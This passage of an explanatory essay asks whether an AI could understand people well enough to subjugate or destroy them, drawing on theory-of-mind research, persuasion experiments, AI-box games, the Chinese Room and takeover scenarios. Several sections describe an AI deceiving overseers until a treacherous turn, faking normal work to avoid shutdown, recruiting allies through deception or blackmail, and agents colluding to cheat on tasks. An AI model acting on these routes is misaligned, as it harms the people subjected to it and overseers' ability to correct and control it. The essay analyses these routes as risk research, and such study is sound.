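# Could an AI Understand Humans Well Enough to Subjugate Them?

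## What it would mean for an AI to perceive and model people

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. People who warn of one usually assume that the machines would understand humans well enough to foresee resistance and persuade some people to help. Some sceptics reply that no machine understands people in that way. Others accept that machines would understand people but find this reassuring, because they think an AI that knew what people wanted would not harm them by mistake. Each position rests on a claim about how well a machine can perceive and model people, and experiments can test much of that claim. A human model here means whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people believe, want or will do.

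Most of the systems under discussion are large language models, which developers train to predict text and then usually train further to converse and carry out tasks. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for example by using software tools. Developers usually build one by wrapping a language model in a "harness", ordinary code that repeatedly sends the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results, without a person guiding each step (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A chatbot can affect people only through what it writes to them, whereas an agent with the right tools can also email strangers, read their replies and try again.

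The fear that machines will take over is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, predicted that machines would succeed mankind as rulers of the earth. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers wipe out the human race. In about 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing told a Manchester audience, in his lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, to expect machines to take control at some stage, much as Butler had imagined. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, made the same case in his book *March of the Machines*. The day after the book appeared, Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, told readers to prepare for "a life of slavery, with human farms and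 maybe even human pets".

These writers predict different fates. Subjugation is lasting control over living people against their will, whereas destruction means killing them. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly on the whole, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. Čapek's robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he is a worker. They come to regret the killing because they cannot make more robots without a lost formula, and the company's physicist, who might have recovered it, is among the dead. Warwick's later picture is the grimmest. A mailing-list post, *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, reproduces a passage from the 1998 edition in which the machines of 2050 keep human labourers in camps, castrate them and trim their brains to remove anger and abstract thought.

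Subjugating people may require more knowledge of them than killing them would. An AI that holds people captive needs them to work and not conspire, so it has a continuing reason to predict their behaviour. An AI that kills them may have to get things right only once. But force can also substitute for insight, as it does in Warwick's camps. The labourers there follow orders given in a very small vocabulary, so the humans do most of the understanding, and the surgery leaves less of their behaviour to predict.

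Forecasts like these tend to rely on the single word "intelligence". *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of Warwick's revised edition, observes that the book mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is more useful to ask about narrower abilities, which researchers can test one at a time.

### Four separate abilities

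Four abilities matter here. A machine might detect that a person is present. It might predict what that person will do. It might explain or predict the person's behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims to them, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. And it might influence what the person believes or does.

Human adults usually have all of these abilities together, but a machine can easily have some without the others. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes mature theory of mind as a framework that we use to classify something we perceive as an agent, and that then guides further inference, prediction and explanation. Children take a large step toward it at about four, when they begin to understand that other people's beliefs may be false.

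An automatic door detects people without modeling them. Its sensor registers a body and the door opens, but nothing in the device represents where the person is going or why. A chatbot may do the reverse, discussing a user's marriage with some insight while having no way to tell whether the user is a person or another program.

A system can also predict what people will do without attributing mental states to them. An electricity company can forecast a jump in demand at half-time in a big football match from past demand and the television schedule, with no theory about what viewers want. Similar shortcuts work in some tests that psychologists designed to reveal theory of mind. In a false-belief task, the test-taker has to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that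 the rule that people look for things where they last saw them is enough to give the right answer, without any reference to belief.

A spectator can attribute beliefs and desires to people without being able to influence them. For example, a program that analysed old surveillance footage might work out exactly what a shoplifter wanted and believed, but years too late for anyone to act on it.

Many simple machines influence people without attributing mental states to them. A slot machine, for example, keeps people playing with only a schedule of payouts. It is less obvious whether conversation can work in a similar way. Moore and colleagues built a game that bears on this question. In the game, a persuader must get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the proposals' effects, while the target knows only some. Telling the target nothing fails,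 and so does telling the target everything, so the persuader has to disclose some facts and withhold others. The right facts to disclose depend on what the target already knows and likes. In the hard version, the persuader has to find that out by asking.

The first target was a bot that changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it. In the hard version, o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, persuaded this bot 6% of the time, below the 10% that the experimenters took as chance. Human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time. o3 disclosed more facts and asked fewer questions than humans did, averaging 5.3 disclosures and 4.7 questions per game, compared with 2.5 and 6.1 for humans. When the experimenters showed the persuader what the bot knew and liked, o3's success rate rose to 65%, while humans did no better than before, at 22%. The experimenters then replaced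 the bot with people, who acted out preferences assigned to them. Against these people, o3 succeeded 51% of the time in the hard version, and human persuaders 34%.

So o3, which had failed to work out what a simple bot wanted, could still persuade real people about half the time. This result should be treated with caution. People volunteer hints about their wishes, which the bot never did, so o3 may have understood its human targets better than it understood the bot. Only 43 of its hard-version games with people remained after exclusions. The poor score against the bot could also reflect weak planning over several turns, and o3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026. Still, the experiment establishes that success at persuasion is poor evidence of skill at attribution.

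### Inferring an aim from an action

Attribution sounds the most like mind-reading of the four, but its core fits on one line. When people plan, they go from an aim to an action. An observer has to go the other way, which is why Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the process that name. The way back runs through Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

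P(aim | action) ∝ P(action | aim) × P(aim)

P(aim) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the aim before seeing anything. P(action | aim) is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the person had that aim. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate aim and then scales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose a woman walks into her kitchen, opens a cupboard and then checks the hook where she hangs her keys. The observer considers whether she wants a cup or her keys. She comes in for a cup more often, so the priors are 0.7 for the cup and 0.3 for the keys. If she wants her keys, the probability of what she just did is fairly high, say 0.8. If she wants a cup, she has little reason to check the hook, so say 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the keys and 0.7 ×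 0.1 = 0.07 for the cup. The probability that she wants her keys is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77, up from 0.3.

The inference depends heavily on the likelihoods, which come from assuming that people pursue their aims more or less efficiently. Baker and colleagues include a number for how reliably people do so. Every detour is strong evidence of a person's aims when this number is high, but behaviour reveals little when it is low. For a woman who habitually wanders about her kitchen, the likelihoods might be 0.5 if she wants her keys and 0.4 otherwise, and the same actions would raise the probability of "wants her keys" only from 0.3 to about 0.35.

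The observer can also use the inferred aims to predict what the woman will do next, by working out what she would do under each aim and weighting each answer by the probability of that aim. Suppose she would try her coat pockets next with probability 0.6 if she wanted her keys and 0.05 if she wanted a cup. The observer would then put the probability that she tries the pockets next at a little under a half, up from roughly a fifth before she went near the hook.

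People seem to reason in roughly this way, at least in simple settings. Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot crossing a maze towards one of three marked goals, paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. The best-fitting version of their model, which allowed the dot to switch goals along the way, closely matched the volunteers' ratings. When a gap in the wall offered a short cut to one goal but the dot went around the wall anyway, volunteers rated that goal less likely. A simpler rule, which picked whichever goal the dot had last moved towards, gave similar answers on many paths, so only the awkward paths could distinguish the two methods. The same difficulty arises whenever someone tries to infer from good predictions how the predictor works.

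The kitchen example has a gap of its own. Suppose the woman's husband moved the keys to a drawer last night, and the observer knows this but she does not. An observer that models only her aim will expect her, if she wants the keys, to go to the drawer. Worse, when she checks the hook, it will treat this as evidence that she does not want them, because someone who knew where the keys were would hardly look there. Put 0.02 in place of 0.8 and the probability of "wants her keys" drops to about 0.08. The observer has to infer what she believes together with what she wants:

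P(belief, aim | action) ∝ P(action | belief, aim) × P(belief, aim)

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of this fuller kind and tests it on stories about a student choosing a food truck. In one story, the student leaves the office, walks past a Korean truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and wrongly believed that the Mexican truck would be round the corner. The fuller model infers the same thing, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. A simpler version, which assumed that the student already knew where every truck was, could not represent the mistake.

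In these experiments the researchers supplied the list of possible aims, but no such list exists in a real kitchen or conversation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose the hypotheses and estimate the likelihoods, then applies Bayes' rule for the final calculation. This combination did better than language models alone. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of which mental states to model, and adjusts that choice as it goes. An ordinary chatbot does no such calculation explicitly. If it has a model of people, that model is somewhere in its billions of learned numbers, and philosophers dispute whether anything in there counts as understanding.

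Someone who wants to be misread can also use the calculation. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies it to animated characters. Software simulates what viewers will infer from a movement, so that an animator can pick the movement that leaves the desired impression. Like a bluffing card player, the animator influences people by predicting what they will infer.

### Understanding without caring

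The kitchen calculation does not require consciousness, and a patient person could do it with pencil and paper. Warwick granted that machines may never be conscious in the way humans are, but he did not think this would stop them from becoming more intelligent than us.

The everyday word "empathy" covers two things. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* separates cognitive empathy, which is correctly identifying what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Cognitive empathy is a form of attribution, but affective empathy and caring about someone (wanting them to do well) are not.

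There is some evidence that people can understand what others think without caring much about hurting them, and can care while struggling to understand. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, of whom 21 had psychopathic tendencies and 21 were autistic. In one task, the boys heard a story about a boy who hides some chocolate from a girl, and had to say where she thought it was. They then learned that she had secretly watched him hide it, and had to say where he thought she would look. The second question tested their understanding of a second-order belief, which is a belief about another person's belief. Other questions asked how much they would care if their own aggression hurt someone. The boys with psychopathic tendencies showed no significant deficit in working out what others thought, but they reported less concern for victims than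 the comparison group. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others thought but reported normal concern.

A group of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate deficit, and *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two later meta-analyses that found deficits of both kinds in psychopathy, with the affective one slightly larger. The separation therefore looks partial in people, but it need not be in a machine, because the formula contains no term for the other person's welfare. A system could use the figure of 0.77 to bring the woman her keys or to lock the door before she finds them.

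## Which routes to enslaving or destroying humanity need a model of people

Writers on AI risk have proposed several ways an AI could defeat humanity. Some require the AI, like the observer in the kitchen, to know what particular people believe and want, while others would work just as well if the AI had no idea that people have minds.

### Talking people round

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the sixth chapter of philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and steer people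 towards actions that suit its plans. An AI that lacked social skills might build them if it were good enough at AI research.

Manipulating a particular person draws on all four abilities. The AI has to know that it is dealing with someone who has the access or authority it needs. It then has to predict how that person will react, usually by working out what they believe and want, and change their mind.

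The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could persuade people to free it is a role-playing game. A common proposal for handling a dangerous AI is to keep it "in a box", able to communicate only by text with its guards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade the guards to let it out. In 2002 he played the AI in two text conversations of at least two hours, each with a different volunteer as gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Under the rules he published afterwards, the AI player may not use real bribes or threats, and the gatekeeper may refuse everything but must keep listening. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody outside the games knows what changed the gatekeepers'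 minds.

Later players give mixed accounts of how much it helps to know the gatekeeper. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* advises against playing with friends, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments better, but it also says that working from a script makes winning easier. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One reader of that post would have met every offer with the same flat refusal. Another would have asked for a night to think and consult other people, which the game does not allow.

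The results are anecdotal, as Yudkowsky said. They show that a clever human can sometimes talk another human into releasing an imaginary AI when only a few dollars are at stake. A real overseer would have more to lose and could consult colleagues. But a real AI could offer real money and take longer than an evening.

An AI could also do without knowing any one gatekeeper well if it could try many people. *Slightly super persuasion will do* proposes that an AI might back many ambitious humans and give more support to those who make progress. Its author points to Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as evidence that people can gain enormous power with human abilities alone. The author's friend had objected that societies, unlike software, notice new tricks and push back. Another objection is that dictators were lucky in their times, but the author replies that backing many people is a good way to deal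 with luck. Scammers and venture capitalists work in a similar way, and their methods show that attempts that use few resources and bring quick feedback can replace a good deal of insight into individuals. This approach helps less if the AI must win over one specific person or needs every failed attempt to go unreported.

An AI could also persuade people without tricks. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that really is in their interests and also serves the persuader, and then show them the evidence. On this view, an AI could be at least as persuasive as honest deals allow. How much insight a deal requires depends on the target. A share dealer can post a price and buy from anyone who accepts it without knowing why they are selling. But an AI that needs the cooperation of a particular official who won't take bribes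 has to find out what that official cares about.

### Deceiving the overseers until it is too late

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, describes Bostrom's other famous scenario, the treacherous turn. Driverless vehicles and military robots make fewer mistakes as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment, find it cooperative and let it out. But the system cooperates only while it is weak, and once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning.

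How well an AI must understand people to carry out the turn depends on why it cooperated. An AI that deliberately hides its aims must know what would alarm its overseers and keep them believing all is well. Bostrom also imagines an AI that malfunctions on purpose, in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they place more trust in a successor with similar goals. That AI would have to predict what the engineers would infer about its design from its failure, which takes a sophisticated theory of mind.

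In another of Bostrom's examples, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the best way to do so is to be helpful and make money. Then the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Examining its plans before then could not have revealed a plot, because it had none. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that an agent may cooperate because trade is its best option until it can take what it wants by force. Neither case requires the AI to model its overseers' beliefs about it.

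Training might nonetheless favour systems that model people. Developers often have people rate an AI's answers, and reinforce whatever scores well. In the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky compares two rules an AI might learn from this. The first is to answer honestly and accurately, and the second is to work out what the rater believes and give the answer the rater will think is correct. Both score equally well when the rater is right, but the second scores better when the rater is wrong, so in the long run the ratings favour it.

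This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards deception, but it does not guarantee that the AI will develop a detailed model of people. Raters' mistakes may be too rare or too inconsistent for the AI to learn much from them. Where they are consistent, a simple habit may be enough to exploit them. For example, if raters reward confidence, the AI only has to sound confident. Karnofsky also assumes, to keep the argument simple, that developers take no specific countermeasures.

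### Force, numbers and indifference

Weapons can make up for a lack of insight into people. An engineered virus would infect people whatever they believed. Armed drones would have to detect people and predict roughly where they would run, but they could do both without attributing beliefs to them. Knowing what the defending generals were thinking would help the AI, as it helps human armies, but a chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing what the grandmaster is thinking. Getting the weapons is harder, because an AI without robots would need people to run the laboratories and factories.

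Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs would not need to be smarter than people if there were enough of them. By defeat Karnofsky means that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The post leaves aside why AIs would attack and starts with arithmetic. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training would then be enough for

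10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work,

which is about 300 million years. Its owner could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

People could switch off the computers that the AIs run on, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies, who would rent servers and property in their own names. The AIs could win these allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them or honestly promising to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. Or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work. Both plans require some understanding of people, but ordinary human skill might be enough, since con artists and spies manage with it. Once the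 AIs were safe from shutdown, the outcome would depend more on factories and weapons than on understanding people.

Much of Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs cooperating with each other against humans. If they did not, AIs belonging to different companies and governments might keep each other in check. There is now some evidence that AI agents can coordinate against their developers' wishes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that worked together over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. But cheating on a shared task is a much smaller undertaking than fighting a war, and it does not show that AIs with different owners and goals would cooperate.

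Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it may have another use for the matter they are made of. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) retells Bostrom's standard example, in which an AI built to make paperclips uses people as raw material. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the institute where Yudkowsky works, says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

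Destroying humanity through indifference seems to require none of the four abilities, just as an engineer can flood a valley for a reservoir without knowing anything about the beetles that live there. Unlike beetles, however, people would notice that something was consuming their farmland and would try to stop it. The AI would either have to be unstoppable already or find some way to deal with the resistance. Indifference therefore explains why an AI might destroy humanity, but any explanation of how it would do so has to include one of the other routes.

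### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route on which no AI has to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms and states that insist on using humans will lose out to those that do not. Strikes and boycotts will then lose their force. States that live on taxes from AI companies may come to resemble oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on them for revenue.

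In the milder version, people stay rich but lose influence over decisions. In the worse one, they cannot afford land or energy, or they live like "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. All of this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. The AIs need a model of people only as far as their jobs require one. An AI companion needs some idea of what its user feels, but an AI that schedules freight needs to know very little about people.

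In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would not slide into this without meaningful opposition, because past societies have reflected on new technologies, fought over them and sometimes changed course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies enriched by AI to spend money to shape policy and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to coordinate.

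Neither side can point to a precedent in which people became economically unnecessary. But if people do resist, as the objection holds, the process can continue only if something overcomes their resistance, and a model of people again becomes useful for that. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Such forecasts might need only good statistics, like a forecast of electricity demand at half-time, but finding the organisers and turning their friends against them would take more than statistics.

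The table sets out what each route requires.

| Route | Detecting people | Predicting them | Attributing beliefs and aims | Influencing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating key people | Needed | Needed | Usually needed; less so with many targets or simple bribes | Needed |
| Deceiving overseers | Needed if the deception is deliberate | Needed if deliberate | Mostly needed if deliberate, though crude habits may work | Needed if deliberate |
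| Attacking with weapons | Depends on the weapon | Helpful | Helpful | Only to obtain the weapons |
| Outnumbering people with human-level AIs | Needed | Needed at an ordinary human level | Needed at that level to recruit allies | Needed until the AIs are safe from shutdown |
| Destroying people through indifference | Not needed unless people resist | Not needed unless people resist | Not needed unless people resist | Not needed unless people resist |
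| Gradually replacing people | Needed in some jobs | Needed in some jobs, and to suppress unrest | Needed in some jobs | Needed in some jobs |

### Whether persuasion comes first

An AI depends most on people before it has its own machines, so the routes available earliest may also require the most influence over people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the concern that an AI could convince humans to act for it before it could act in the world on its own.

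In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that superhuman manipulation would be a key capability on many of the earliest and most likely routes to takeover, and that AI safety researchers mostly treat it as one concern among many. Linch defines persuasion broadly to include lying, emotional pressure, misleading people with true facts and changing what they expect others to do. For example, a general who believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it and so help to make the belief true. The definition excludes crude force, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone, and crude payments.

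Linch uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best humans, such as Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at politics. The term does not imply an ability to hypnotize people. Linch rates the AIs of mid-2026 well below this level, somewhere between an average person and a professional in real-world settings, though higher in laboratory tests.

The broad definition makes the claim easier to accept, since all but a few takeovers by a physically dependent AI would involve some deception or alliance. It is harder to show that the persuasion must be superhuman. Karnofsky's AIs use human-level skills to recruit their allies, and an AI might find some of the helpers it needed through crude payments.

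A note in the essay says Linch wrote most of it before the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch still thinks much of the analysis points in the right direction, but now considers superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. One reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that humans may be harder for machines to beat at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has selected humans far more for persuading each other. The reader had doubts about this, because language models already seem fairly persuasive.

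The order in which an AI gains research and persuasion skills matters a great deal. An AI that could automate research might design robots and weapons without ever becoming an exceptional persuader, which would make persuasion less central. But it might also use its research skills to become one, as Bostrom suggested, and persuasion would then be no less central.

### Ruling people and killing them

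Killing everyone would be difficult, and an attack that left survivors would warn them. But a ruler has to succeed year after year. If an AI had a 99% chance of keeping control of its subjects in any given year, independent of other years, its chance of keeping control for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a yearly chance of about 99.9%.

Unlike the woman in the kitchen, the subjects would also have strong reason to mislead the AI, as a prisoner digging a tunnel has reason to hide it from the guards. If the AI relied on human guards, they might be disloyal too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse orders. The AI would need to know who was loyal and who was pretending, which requires attributing beliefs and aims to people who are trying to conceal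 them.

Robots would make it much easier to subjugate people without understanding them. Robot guards would have no family ties to the people they control that might make them disobey orders, and strong walls can hold prisoners even if nobody knows what they intend. Cameras everywhere would reduce much of the task to detecting forbidden behaviour. So subjugation requires more understanding than destruction mainly when the ruler depends on its subjects' cooperation or lacks the force to do without it.

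The same robots would remove the most obvious reason to keep subjects. Butler expected machines to look after people because the machines would need their labour, but robots that could build and repair other robots would not need it. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes humanity as a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. On this view, an AI would use people to build infrastructure and then discard them. A reader of the post asked what an AI would do if it could persuade anyone but could not run civilisation without humans. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. If so, the period of forced human labour might be short.

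Some reasons to keep people would remain. People might know something the machines did not, as Čapek's robots discovered when nobody left alive could tell them how to make more robots. The AI's goal might also refer to people. The AI that wanted a happy sponsor would have to keep the sponsor alive, though it would need to know more about the brain's pleasure centres than about the sponsor's opinions. And human rulers who controlled an army of robots might want subjects for reasons of their own. Once robots can do the work more cheaply, people therefore look less likely to be kept as a permanent workforce of slaves than to be held captive for some other purpose.

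### The kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Sparrow argues that even well-treated pets are slaves, so a benevolent superintelligence would still be a disaster for human freedom.

The argument uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at will, without having to respect the interests of those it affects. A democratic government can interfere without dominating, because citizens can contest its decisions and ultimately remove it. Nobody could remove a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit its power, so it would dominate people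 even if it never harmed them.

Sparrow argues that even if an AI consulted people and did only what they asked, they would still depend on its willingness to keep listening. Sparrow admits that guaranteeing the AI would never turn on them pushes the idea of domination to its limits, but maintains that they would still be at the mercy of an AI that could destroy them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for the AI ever to want to destroy them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent could also make permanent a mistaken idea of what is good for us.

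On Sparrow's account, an AI does not need a model of people to be their master, though a kind master would need some idea of what was good for them. Its subjects would have to study the AI. Sparrow compares them to employees, and to women in the power of men, who learn to anticipate what the powerful person wants and to avoid causing displeasure.

The conclusion depends heavily on the premise that people could not check the AI, which Sparrow calls an article of faith in the literature on superintelligence. If people could still shut the system down, or restrain it through laws they controlled, the argument would not apply. Domination in Pettit's sense is also broader than subjugation, because a superintelligence that left everyone alone would dominate them without subjugating them. Sparrow's argument gives people a reason to refuse that arrangement, but it does not show that the arrangement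 is equivalent to Warwick's labour camps. Sparrow also allows that people might be right to accept it in some circumstances.

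## Arguments over whether a machine could understand people at all

Several of the ways an AI might defeat humans require it to deceive, recruit or watch people. Those methods might fail if no machine could understand people, and some philosophers have argued for decades that none can. Part of the disagreement is over what "understanding" means. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, that the word has no agreed definition, and they describe a recent attempt to classify its uses. On an ability-based account, a machine understands something if it behaves suitably and passes the tests, while a model-based account also requires suitable internal representations. A chatbot that comforted grieving users well using only stock phrases might understand grief on the first account but not the second. Some philosophers also require a mind that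 consciously grasps what words mean.

### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale built programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

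The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to which others, identifying them only by shape. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

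The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents the reasoning in two premises. "Strong AI" here is the view that the right program is enough to produce understanding.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

Therefore strong AI is false.

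Many critics accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but say that he is only a part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". Other critics point out that if someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't describe Searle. They argue that any understanding the program creates would therefore belong to someone other than Searle, so his own ignorance is no evidence against it.

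Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but the takeover question does not depend on it, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the rule book were good enough to produce a letter that persuaded the guard to unlock the room, the guard would open the door whether or not anyone inside understood the letter. The thought experiment concerns what might be missing even when performance is perfect, so it cannot show that the performance has a limit.

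In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that computers' lack of consciousness removes the danger of a malicious superintelligence, because real malice requires consciousness. He also denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes the review and replies by imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush them. That person would care which moves Deep Blue chose and how good they were, not whether it met a definition of "chess player". Software can also do harm without malice, as in 2012, when faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

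So Searle's argument does not rule out machines harming people, even if it rules out machines hating them. He allowed that a conscious programmer could build robots to kill every human they recognised. Consciousness could still matter in one way, as MIRI admits. Nobody knows what role it plays in human thinking, and a machine might need it to model other minds as well as we do. If so, machines without it would predict people less accurately, and experiments could detect the difference.

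More recent arguments that machines cannot understand people often don't rule out danger from AI either. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes an AI tool as "dark inside", with no feelings and no sense of its place in the world. When Vallor put this to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, he asked why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain performs. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable AI is dangerous in defence and infrastructure, but objects to calling such systems "superhuman".

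### Bodies and shared practices

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, made an argument that does predict failures. In a 1965 report and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that researchers could write human understanding down as explicit rules. He argued that people act sensibly by relying on skills and habits that they never put into words. Rules cannot replace these skills and habits, because someone has to judge when each rule applies, and a rule for making that judgement would need a further rule. People acquire them by living in a body and growing up among others who share their practices, and a computer has done neither.

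One of Dreyfus's examples was the chair. To know what a chair is, a person has to know how bodies bend and tire, and how chairs go with tables, meals and lectures. A list of shapes and materials would miss all this. *Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, quotes his description of intelligence as "knowing one's way around in the world". It concludes that algorithms have no understanding of any kind because they have no body and no world.

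Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of 1972, which relied on handwritten rules. Language models learn from examples instead, so the regress of rules does not apply to them directly. But Dreyfus extended the argument to learning machines in a 1992 edition. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and he thought our bodies, needs and emotions determine which ones strike us as natural. In his view, a network without a body, needs or emotions would generalise in ways people find bizarre.

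Keller and Eisenmann discuss puzzles about a character who finds a mislabelled bag. When the bag was transparent, language models often failed to notice that the character could see what was in it. They had read about transparent bags but had never seen one. Many of the errors disappeared when researchers stated that the character could see inside. This gives some support to Dreyfus's diagnosis, since the models lacked experience that any toddler has. But it counts against the idea that only a body can supply what is missing, because adding a sentence corrected many of the errors. People blind from birth also learn a great deal about what others can see, largely from conversation, although they have bodies and a shared human life to build on.

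The embodiment argument is therefore a good reason to expect strange gaps in a machine's model of humans, but a much weaker reason to expect no such model at all, particularly now that many AI systems process images and sound as well as text.

### Meaning from text alone

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them:

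M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that match them. In their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, which usually concerns something outside language, such as coffee or a train. A system trained only on text sees expressions but never the intents paired with them, so they concluded that it has no way to learn the relation.

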